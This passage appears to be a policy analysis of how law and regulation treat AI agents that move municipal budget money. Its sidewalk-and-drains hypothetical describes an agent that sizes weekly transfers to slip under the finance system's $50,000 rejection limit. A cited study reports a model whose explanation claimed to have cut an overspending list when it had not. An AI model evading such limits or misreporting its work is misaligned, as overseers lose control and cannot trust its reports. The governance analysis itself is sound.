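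Their analysis of statutes that don't mention software also relied on *Chevron* deference, a 1984 doctrine that required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under *Chevron*, they found it hard to see a court rejecting an agency's view that it could use machine learning. They warned that the doctrine might change, and in 2024 the Supreme Court overturned it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The ruling doesn't affect the comparison with thermometers and junior staff, but a federal agency can no longer count on a court deferring to its view that the statute allows software. The change matters less for city staff, since *Chevron* concerned federal agencies.

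A footnote in the article may be more useful to cities than the *Chevron* argument. In 2001, before they became judges, David Barron and Elena Kagan proposed that courts defer more to decisions for which agency leaders take personal responsibility. Coglianese and Lehr suggested that, by the same logic, courts might examine software more closely if only junior staff chose its goals. In the sidewalk example, the public works department set up the agent, and neither the council nor the finance officer had to think about what it was for.

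### Goals an agent sets along the way

All of this assumes that, as Coglianese and Lehr wrote, machine-learning algorithms "do not set their own objective functions". In their model of automated rulemaking, programmers write out the possible rules in advance, and the software simulates the effects of each and selects the one that scores best. They allowed that the results might be surprising, but people would still have written every option.

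An AI agent works without such a list. If told to keep the drains clear, it might decide that it needs a $500,000 reserve before winter. It might then take the money from the sidewalk budget because spending there is slow, and keep each weekly transfer at $45,000 because the finance system rejects anything over $50,000. A person set the overall goal, but the agent chose the reserve, the sidewalk budget and the weekly amount, which determine how much sidewalk repair the city loses.

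A defender of the premise could fairly reply that people also set intermediate targets. A public works director whose council wants clear drains does this, and nobody thinks the director has seized the council's power. But the law gives that judgment to the director's office, and the director can lose the office for using it badly. Budget disputes are also mostly about intermediate choices, since everyone on a council presumably wants both clear drains and safe sidewalks.

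So the premise is still literally true of an agent whose overall goal comes from a person, but it guarantees much less than it did in 2017. (Whether the underlying model also has goals from its training is a separate worry.) A city could restore something like the original conditions by letting the agent choose only from a short list of transfers that the finance officer has already written, but the city would then lose most of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

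### Advising and deciding

The US Supreme Court has since considered the line between supportive and determinative use in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), a case involving a private company instead of software. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers must pay into it. Each quarter the FCC sets a percentage, the contribution factor, by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2%, so a carrier that projected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million.

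A private non-profit company produces the projections. Consumers' Research, the group that brought the case, argued that the FCC had in effect let this company set the charge. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. In an opinion by Justice Kagan, it held that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for "non-binding advice". The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules it follows. Before the projections take effect, the FCC also reviews them and revises them if necessary. The Court contrasted this with the 1936 coal case, where private producers could bind their competitors.

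The ruling applies to cities only by analogy, because it interprets the federal Constitution and an agent is neither a company nor a person, although the vendor that runs one may be a company. The doctrine on private power may not last. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Justice Jackson wrote separately to express scepticism about whether it should exist. But the practical test is easy to apply to a budget, since it depends on whether an official can approve, reject or change the result before it binds anyone. An agent passes if it drafts transfers for the finance officer but fails if it posts them directly.

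After the FCC publishes the contribution factor, it has 14 days to make changes, and then the factor is "deemed approved". The FCC has already reviewed the projections by the time the 14 days begin. Its procedure therefore gives only limited support to a city rule that lets an agent's transfers take effect unless the finance officer objects within two weeks. Under that rule, a transfer could take effect without the finance officer having reviewed it.

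The company's job is also narrower than the agent's. It estimates the numbers that go into a formula the FCC wrote, while the agent in the sidewalk example chose which item should lose money and how much.

The scope of the power may matter too. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, noted Justice Kavanaugh's point in the same case that the acceptable degree of discretion depends on the scope of the power. If local courts agreed, a city could more easily defend an agent that moves $500 at a time, up to a low annual total, than one that can take nearly all the money from a budget item.

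### Expertise and explanation

Calo and Citron think arguments about doctrine miss the larger problem. Courts let Congress pass some of its lawmaking power to agencies because the world is too complicated for a few hundred legislators, and because agencies can build expertise and respond to changing conditions. If an agency then hands its decisions to a system that its own officials cannot explain or adjust, it gives up the qualities that justified its power. In Calo and Citron's view, Coglianese and Lehr confused the courts' test for delegation with the reasons behind the test.

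The evidence comes mainly from lawsuits against state agencies. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems", and officials admitted they did not know how it worked. Michigan spent nearly $45 million on software that accused unemployment claimants of fraud. In the software's first year, fines rose from $3 million to $69 million. The state later reviewed the fraud cases and reversed 64% of them.

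Calo and Citron acknowledge that the cases that reach court are probably among the worst, and that officials could in principle become experts in their own systems. Both examples involve benefits for individuals, where a mistake does more immediate harm than a transfer between two public works items.

Their argument applies only in part to budgets. Councils let staff move money partly because staff know more about matters such as drains, and partly because pipes burst between council meetings, which may happen only twice a month. An agent serves the second purpose very well, but it undermines the first if staff stop understanding the choices. A finance officer who has to report twelve transfers to the council, and cannot explain why the money could be taken from sidewalks, is no longer contributing the knowledge for which the council trusted him or her. This is an argument about whether the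 officer deserves the power, though, and would not by itself make the transfers unlawful.

Coglianese argues in a 2021 article that an agency could justify using an algorithm without explaining its inner workings. A regulator can fine a company for storing food at the wrong temperature without explaining how a thermometer works, as long as the thermometer is accurate. An agency could describe the type of algorithm, state its objective and show that it meets this objective at least as well as the existing process. That would work for the part of a budget agent that forecasts blocked drains, because the city can count the blocked drains in winter and compare the result with the forecast.

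The comparison with a measuring instrument would not work for the transfer itself. A technician can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but there is no known correct balance between spending on sidewalks and drains. Bell makes the general point that algorithms cannot resolve questions of value, and Coglianese and Lehr say much the same about the choices that go into a rule. An agent could predict every flood correctly and still give drains more weight than the council would.

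### Australia, Germany and France

Courts and legislatures elsewhere have dealt more directly with whether an official decision requires a human decision-maker. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

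All three judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had not reached any conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision to waive it.

Justice Kerr dissented, saying the majority's description of a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because automated systems already made many government decisions. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter just by saying they had meant something else. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also favours a flexible, modern reading of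 "decision". But Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to Australia's highest court failed, and warns that the tax office could now make the same argument about other automated letters.

On the majority's reasoning, the agent's transfers might not be decisions, because nobody reached a conclusion about sidewalks on any of the twelve Mondays. The person who switched on the agent reached a conclusion only about using it. If the transfers had no legal effect, the sidewalk appropriation would still be $1.2 million whatever the ledger showed, and a drainage company's contract could turn out to rely on money that had never legally been transferred. That would protect the council's authority but harm an outsider who had done nothing wrong, much as the ruling harmed Pintarich.

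Section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 provides for computer programs to make decisions that stand as the agency's own. A statute governing budget transfers could do the same.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. This is nearly the reverse of Coglianese and Lehr's scheme, in which discretionary actions are the easiest to automate, partly because the two use discretion in different senses. Coglianese and Lehr mean decisions that courts leave alone, while the German rule concerns decisions that require a choice.

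France's Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, was more concerned with control over the software. In June 2018 it upheld a law that let authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but it required the authority to understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it had worked in their case. It therefore ruled out relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's supervision and approval. An agent that keeps notes and acts on them in later weeks might fall under that ban, even if the underlying model never changes.

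Neither the German nor the French rule covers an ordinary budget transfer. A German administrative act must settle an individual case and have direct legal effect outside the administration, and the French ruling concerns decisions about particular people or organisations. Moving money from sidewalks to drains meets neither test. The rules could apply later if the city used the transfer as a reason to cancel somebody's grant. A court could, however, apply the definition of a decision in *Pintarich* to the transfer itself. The case concerned a federal tax power, and both sides accepted that using the power required a decision, but the majority took its definition from an earlier refugee case and saw no reason to confine it.

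### Lessons for delegating to AI

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) examines what people who want to delegate decisions to AI can learn from administrative law. Legislatures and courts have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their assigned purpose. Someone who relies on a capable AI system has a similar problem. The paper is explicitly preliminary, and because it concerns the governance of AI itself, its lessons apply to city budgets only by analogy.

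One lesson is to delegate only for specific, limited purposes and to leave some decisions entirely to people. Another is that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency chose the right safety standard can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave reasons. Those must be the reasons the agency acted on, not ones it made up afterwards. The same requirement would be useful for AI agents, because they can produce a fluent justification for almost any transfer.

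Caputo's example closest to a budget is an AI company that must divide a limited number of safety testers among its systems. Caputo thinks it might be reasonable to let an AI make the allocation, with explanations for its choices and human approval of "huge shifts".

It is hard for a city to decide what counts as huge. Each transfer in the sidewalk example was only 3.75% of the sidewalk money, so a rule applied to each transfer separately might never have involved a person. If the council instead required sign-off once an item had lost 10% of its original sum, the limit for sidewalks would be $120,000. The first two transfers, totaling $90,000, would have gone through, and the agent would have had to stop and ask for approval on the third Monday.

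## Whether AI laws cover budget decisions

A council can write a stop like that into its own rules. Laws on AI could also require one, but most of them apply only when a decision affects a particular person. Several would cover a program that cut one resident's home-care hours, but usually none would cover an agent that moved $540,000 from sidewalks to storm drains, even though that might affect far more people. The main exceptions are rules that protect infrastructure or public safety, which don't require anyone to identify a victim.

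Most of these laws don't bind American cities, because the EU's rules apply in Europe and the Canadian and US federal rules apply to national government. We therefore ask whether each law would cover the twelve transfers if a body subject to it had made them.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, according to the Austrian regulator RTR, including policing, migration, education and employment. Public budgeting isn't one of them, but the list does include two related areas, essential public services and critical infrastructure.

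The entry on public services covers AI that authorities use to evaluate whether a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) is eligible for an essential benefit or service, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a system that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people as high-risk, because it influences who gets care. It also counts a system that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefits. It excludes a system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement, because no natural person is claiming anything. By that reasoning, an agent that moves money from sidewalks to drains also falls outside the entry, since it never assesses anyone.

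The case is harder if the agent took the $540,000 from a $1.2 million home-care item instead. If an hour of care costs $40, the city could then pay for 16,500 hours instead of 30,000. A second program that divided the remaining hours among clients would be high-risk under the AI Act, as in the Commission's example. The agent that caused the shortage by removing 13,500 hours probably would not be. A client's lawyer could argue that a smaller budget "reduces" the service, but every high-risk example the Commission gives for this entry involves assessing or selecting people, or helping someone who does.

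The entry on critical infrastructure doesn't depend on individuals. It covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission counts a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water as a safety component, but not a predictive maintenance tool if the infrastructure has other safeguards and can operate safely without it. The agent in the sidewalk example reads reports of blocked drains and pays for repairs, so it is closer to the maintenance tool.

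The EU narrowed this entry in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as service efficiency or automation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor that sells a budget agent as an efficiency tool would have a good case that the entry doesn't cover it, but a weaker one if the city relied on the agent to keep floodwater out of a drinking-water reservoir.

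Annex III also covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for them. The Commission excludes software that identifies flood-prone areas and suggests ways to protect them. Software that helps set priorities for placing flood-prevention equipment before a likely emergency is covered but exempt, because human analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. An agent that dispatched the equipment itself would presumably lose that exemption. An agent that only moves money in the ledger probably falls outside this entry as well, because it doesn't dispatch services or equipment.

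These examples carry less weight than the Act itself because they reflect the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

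### Article 14 and when it applies

If a city's system is high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

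Article 14 also requires the company that supplies the system to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on suppliers neglects causes in a system's design and in the workplace where people use it. A finance officer with 200 transfers to approve in a morning might know all about automation bias and still approve them without checking.

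These rules do not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 requires such approval only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For the home-care program, a city could comply by having staff who monitor the results and can intervene, if that oversight was adequate for the risk. Other articles require public bodies to assess how most listed systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. They also give people a right to an explanation of the AI's role when a decision made using one of these systems significantly harms them. Systems listed only as critical infrastructure are exempt from both requirements.

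No city has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. In an October 2026 update, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) listed one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

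The Act gives systems already on the market more time to comply with its high-risk duties. If a supplier sold the first copy of a system before December 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly, later copies get the extra time too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A council could therefore buy a home-care program in 2029 and still have time before the duties begin. Frequent updates could end this grace period early, and the models underlying AI agents change often.

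The July amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are qualified to assess. The Act classifies agents by their purpose, as it does other software, so the code doesn't make them high-risk.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

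Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a decision even if an employee signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an automated ranking of home-care clients could be covered even though a council employee formally sets the hours.

The sidewalk transfers are much further from what Article 22 of the GDPR covers. If the city puts off repairing a sidewalk, a wheelchair user may be unable to get to the bus stop. The transfer may affect her significantly, but the agent didn't process her data or make a decision about her. It may have read the names of residents who reported blocked drains, and other parts of the GDPR would protect that information. But the decision isn't about those residents either, so Article 22 would not give anyone a right to contest the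 transfer.

English councils are subject to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that allow more automated decisions. The new rules still concern decisions that significantly affect the person whose data the system uses. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword the EU's Article 22 kept the same focus.

### Canada's directive and the US federal memo

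Canada's federal rules apply to more kinds of software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies to departments that fully or partly automate an administrative decision, with AI or other technology. The directive defines an administrative decision as one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". Stopping somebody's benefit clearly qualifies. A budget transfer changes how much two managers may spend, and a court would be unlikely to regard that amount as a legal right of either manager or of a resident. The guide says that AI used outside administrative decisions must still meet other requirements, such as those on security and privacy.

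The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into production, and to update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. The department must notify people before a decision and tell them how to challenge it. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. These details may have changed, since the government was reviewing the directive for a fourth time and, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, planned to publish the result in late spring 2025.

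The US federal rules have the broadest trigger of the four. They come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, usually known as M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" under the memo if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect can be on an individual or organisation, such as on their civil rights or their access to housing and critical government services, or more generally on health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety.

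This wording might cover the transfers. The agent's output was the only basis for them, and its choices affected flood protection and the condition of sidewalks. It is less clear whether the effect was significant. One $45,000 transfer might not have a significant effect, but the memo classifies a use of AI as a whole, so an agency should consider what the agent could do over a year. If it could take nearly all the money for sidewalk repair, calling its effect insignificant would be hard to defend.

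The White House budget office's AI memo lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and decisions on benefits. An official who disagrees about one of these must explain why in writing. Moving budget money isn't on the list, so an agency could conclude with little paperwork that it isn't high-impact. The memo also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a strict formula for moving money for drains would not count as AI.

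For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system, monitor it, train its operators and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must check the assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. The agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, but their chief AI officers can waive requirements, and small, short pilots are exempt. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a resident could not sue to enforce the appeal.

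### Rules closer to city hall

State laws often focus on individuals too. New York's LOADinG Act, as signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems without meaningful human review to deliver public assistance or to perform functions that materially affect an individual's rights, safety or welfare. Lawmakers amended it within months to put more emphasis on an inventory of AI systems and on disclosure of tools used in employment decisions. Even the original version applied to state agencies, not cities, and would have been a poor fit for a transfer between public works items.

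Texas went further with Senate Bill 1964, passed in 2025, which also covers local governments. Its stricter standards apply to AI that makes or controls a decision with a significant effect on a person's access to a government service. These standards may not cover a city's decision to delay pavement repairs, because although a pavement is a public service in the everyday sense, the delay doesn't refuse it to anyone in particular.

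New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, including tools that determine which resources go to particular groups or individuals. The law excludes tools for purely internal management, such as ordering office supplies or processing payments, if they don't materially affect the public. The city would probably have to report a budget agent that cuts sidewalk repair funding by 45%, because the cut affects people who walk, even though the agent might look like an internal accounting tool. The public would then learn that the agent exists, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve its transfers or hear an appeal.

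City policies on generative AI are stricter about review but mostly address written material. In 2023, Seattle and Boston told staff to check what such tools produced before using it. That plainly covers a chatbot's memo recommending a transfer, but it is less clear how it applies when an agent posts the transfer itself, because there is no draft to check. Portland's review of new tools could catch such an agent before it posts any transfers.

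The table compares the national rules and New York City's reporting law.

| Instrument | Trigger | Human oversight | Appeal or explanation | The twelve transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A use listed in Annex III | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Explanation for a person significantly harmed, except for infrastructure uses | Probably outside |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect on a person | Human intervention or other safeguards | Right to contest, or safeguards set by law | Outside |
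| Canada's directive | A fully or partly automated administrative decision | A person decides at the two highest impact levels | Information on how to challenge the decision | Probably outside |
| M-25-21 | AI is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people, safety or infrastructure | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | Human review and appeal when appropriate | Possibly inside |
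| Local Law 35 | A tool that materially affects the public | None | None | Probably reportable |

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is voluntary. It was written specifically for agents, so its advice depends mainly on what an agent can do and how much harm that could cause. The advice applies whether the agent makes decisions about people or about infrastructure such as drains.

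The framework advises organisations to assess the risks first and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should then make particular people responsible for the agent and require human approval at significant points, such as before actions that are hard to reverse. The framework also recommends testing and monitoring the agent and training the people who use it.

A city that followed this advice might let the agent read drain reports and draft transfers but give it no login to the purchasing system, so it could not commit money to a contractor. The twelve transfers could still go through without approval, because a ledger entry is easy to reverse and the framework lets each organisation decide which actions need approval.

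## Setting the agent's goals and spending limits

If a person had reviewed each of the twelve transfers before the agent posted it, they would probably have approved each one. Each Monday, they would have seen a list of blocked drains, a sidewalk item with plenty of unspent money and a request for $45,000. If the agent's goal was to keep the drains clear, it gave sidewalks no value, but the reviewer could not have learned that from a weekly request. The city would have had to catch the problem earlier, when someone wrote the goal and decided how much money the agent could move.

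### Choices that come before the output

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Santoro (2026) writes about government AI in general. Officials tend to assume that they remain accountable as long as a person reviews the software's output or can override it, which Santoro calls the "oversight fallacy". Santoro argues that people make the most important choices during design, before there is any output to review: which objectives to pursue, which data to use and which trade-offs to accept. Extra review can catch a malfunction, but it does little about software that works as its designers intended.

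Santoro gives the example of an invented company, Zenith Urban Intelligence, which sells a mid-sized city a platform for coordinating traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgeting. After some early gains, the city authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives without continuous human approval. Infrastructure investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols increase where recorded incidents are high, and the extra officers record more incidents, so the platform's predictions seem to come true. No single decision is clearly wrong, but officials cannot fully explain how the platform balanced its competing goals.

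Two kinds of error can produce a result like this. Administrative errors concern calibration, data selection and monitoring. Political errors occur when officials fail to define and authorise a trade-off, such as how much efficiency to give up for equity. In the sidewalk example, counting the same blocked drain twice would be an administrative error, and leaving sidewalks out of the goal would be a political one. The two can be hard to separate. For example, having the agent rely on residents' reports looks like a technical choice until someone maps the results and sees that more money goes to neighbourhoods where people report more.

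Zenith is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often this happens. Santoro's real examples, including child welfare risk scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York, don't involve agents that move budget money. Review can do more than Santoro suggests if the reviewer sees running totals. Someone who looked at the first five transfers together would have noticed that sidewalks had lost $225,000. But the reviewer couldn't tell whether that was too much without knowing what the council wanted.

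Santoro proposes four kinds of guardrail, meaning limits that a city builds into a system before using it:

- Objective guardrails define what the system may optimise. For example, it might have to balance efficiency against a rule that no neighbourhood should systematically lose out.
- Data guardrails specify which data it may use, require a record of where the data came from and restrict sensitive characteristics or stand-ins for them.
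- Deployment guardrails set out when it can act alone and when it must refer a decision to a person.
- Retraining and monitoring guardrails determine when the city must review, update or shut down the system, and can pause it automatically if its results leave an expected range.

Legislatures would set the minimum rules, and city leaders and agencies would turn them into policies for each use. Vendors would have to show that their products follow those policies before they could win a contract. This is practical because a city has the most leverage over a vendor before signing a contract. But if the council hasn't settled the trade-offs by then, the purchasing office may end up settling them.

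### A ranking that depends on one number

An invented ranking shows how much can depend on a single setting. A city scores two budget items from 0 to 1 on savings, meaning the future costs that the work avoids, and on equity, meaning how much it helps the residents who most need help. Sidewalks score 0.3 on savings and 0.9 on equity. Storm drains score 0.8 and 0.4. The agent gives savings a weight of w and equity the remaining 1 − w, so the totals are:

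- Sidewalks: 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.6w
- Drains: 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

Both items score 0.6 when w = 0.5. At w = 0.45, sidewalks lead by 0.63 to 0.58, and at w = 0.55, drains lead by 0.62 to 0.57. This small change in w reverses which item loses money, even though conditions on the streets are the same.

A budget analyst could have chosen w, or a vendor's engineer who needed a default value. The council probably voted for a budget, and perhaps for a list of priorities that included savings and equity, but it is unlikely to have voted on 0.45 against 0.55. The scores are also choices. If the analyst had given sidewalks 0.8 for equity instead of 0.9, the order would flip at about w = 0.44, and drains would narrowly win at 0.45.

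*Margin Play* (2026) simulates public policy in the Brazilian state of Maranhão, with an agent that represents the state government and divides its budget. The agent's formula gives infrastructure a weight of 0.20, education and health 0.12 each, and equity 0.10. Visibility, which represents the electoral cycle, gets 0.20. A real government would probably not publish a formula in which visible spending counted twice as much as equity. But because this formula is written down, anyone who reads it can object to the weights, while most residents can't object to priorities that a budget director keeps in their head.

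Telling the agent to "be fair" doesn't solve the problem. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) cite a proven trade-off between total benefit and fairness in the rules for participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which public projects to fund. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Like Us?* that fairness also has several formal definitions, none of which can always be satisfied. They asked language models whether their share of pirate treasure was acceptable, or whether they would rather swap it. In the three models whose reasoning they analysed, the standard of fairness depended mainly on the question's wording. Judging one's own share of treasure is very different from running a budget, but the wording of a city's goal could easily affect its agent in the same way.

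### What models choose when nobody sets the weights

If a city leaves the trade-off out of its instructions, the result depends on the model the agent runs on. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán tested this in *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in April 2026 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model did this six times per country with the same instructions, producing 48 budgets in total.

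For Spain, GPT-4o allocated an average of 7.9% to pensions, while Claude allocated 25.6%. Some models' allocations also varied between runs. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across its six runs. Claude's share for pensions stayed between 24% and 26% in Spain but ranged from 15% to 26% in Germany, so a city can't assume that a model with consistent answers to one budget question will be consistent on the next.

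Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán put more emphasis on the gap between the models' allocations and real spending. Pensions take 40% to 45% of European social spending, but the models gave them about 15%. Housing got more than 8%, against a real share of about 2%. The researchers think the models reflect public debate, in which housing is prominent, more than actual accounts. That is plausible, but the instructions also mentioned housing problems in both countries. The comparison is also uneven because the models had to fund education from the same total, while the listed real shares leave it out. Those shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, and add up to roughly 94% at their midpoints. The differences between models, and between runs of the same model, are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that comparison.

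Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks, which stood for work opportunities, to a group of 12 smaller models. They measured efficiency by correct answers relative to cost, and fairness by how evenly the allocator spread the tasks, and multiplied the two into one score. The best model scored 30.1. A simple rule that always chose whoever had received the fewest tasks scored 36.5, and choosing at random scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the 20 models. (The combined score is itself a choice of weights, and someone who cared only about efficiency would rank the models differently.)

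Instructions unrelated to fairness also changed the allocations. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An IT team that shortened an agent's explanations to save money could therefore change how the agent divides a budget, without anyone thinking of that as a policy decision. Offering rewards for equal treatment or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but usually reduced efficiency.

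Participatory budgeting is closer to city work. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave three open models 24 cases, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The models had to choose the projects that would please voters most without exceeding the budget. About a quarter of the answers broke the budget limit or the required format. On average, the models achieved around 68% of the voter benefit of a short conventional algorithm. In one case, a model spent only $137,000 of a $500,000 budget, while the algorithm spent $481,400.

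In another answer, which is more worrying for a finance officer, the model picked five projects that cost about $816,000 against a budget of $500,000. Its explanation mentioned the overspend and, according to that explanation, the list had been cut to three projects. The submitted list still had all five, so anyone who read only the explanation would have thought the budget balanced.

Damle and Faltings are more hopeful than one might expect from these figures, because the models did about as well when they received voters' preferences in ordinary language or had to guess them from details such as age and education. A city might reasonably use a model to read residents' comments and conventional software to do the calculations.

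The form of the question can also affect the answer. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used AI models to imitate voters in a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. Human voters' choices were 97.1% consistent across different types of ballot, compared with 71% to 76% for the models. Counting methods that gave groups of voters proportional influence reduced the effect of these errors on which projects won. A single budget agent lacks this protection because its choices are not combined with those of other voters.

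These preferences matter even if the agent only makes recommendations. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants then discussed their choices with a chatbot and submitted a final budget. Some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to lean liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised it by an average of 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Participants who recognised the bias were still influenced by it. The researchers made these chatbots biased on purpose, so the results don't show how biased ordinary models are.

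Most of the models in these experiments are well behind today's best, which would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But better arithmetic would not help an agent determine how much a city values its sidewalks.

### Why a council might prefer to stay vague

Councils have a good reason not to vote on the weight w. A member whose district floods and a member whose constituents use wheelchairs can both vote for "safe and reliable streets" and tell voters that they won. If they have to choose between setting w at 0.45 and 0.55, one of them must lose in public. Vague wording lets the budget pass, and staff can then settle cases one at a time and make it up to a neighbourhood that did badly last year.

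But this works because staff know roughly what the compromise was. A public works director has probably sat through the meetings and will hear from an angry council member if sidewalks lose too much. An agent has only the information people give it. Without being told about the compromise, it would make a trade-off that no council member had chosen, and the experiments above suggest that its choices would depend on the model, the wording and sometimes the particular run.

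The council could preserve some of the vagueness by agreeing on a range of weights. Suppose every member can accept a weight on savings somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent would calculate the ranking at both ends and move money only if the same item ranked first each time. (Each total changes linearly with the weight, so an item that ranks first at both ends also ranks first everywhere in between.) In the invented ranking, sidewalks lead by 0.72 to 0.52 at w = 0.3, and drains lead by 0.68 to 0.48 at w = 0.7, so the agent would have to leave the money alone and refer the question to the council.

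Members could also agree on limits. Even if they can't agree on a value for w, they might readily agree that no item should lose more than a tenth of its money without a vote. Such a limit reduces the harm a bad goal can do, though it doesn't improve the goal itself. Both ideas are untested suggestions, and the range would be useless if members' views were so far apart that the agent always had to stop.

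### Limits that the finance system can enforce

A city can write a spending limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the finance software. Damle and Faltings told the models they tested to respect the budget strictly, and some answers still exceeded it. This is a reason to build the limit into the software, where a ledger can reject any entry above it whether or not the agent follows instructions.

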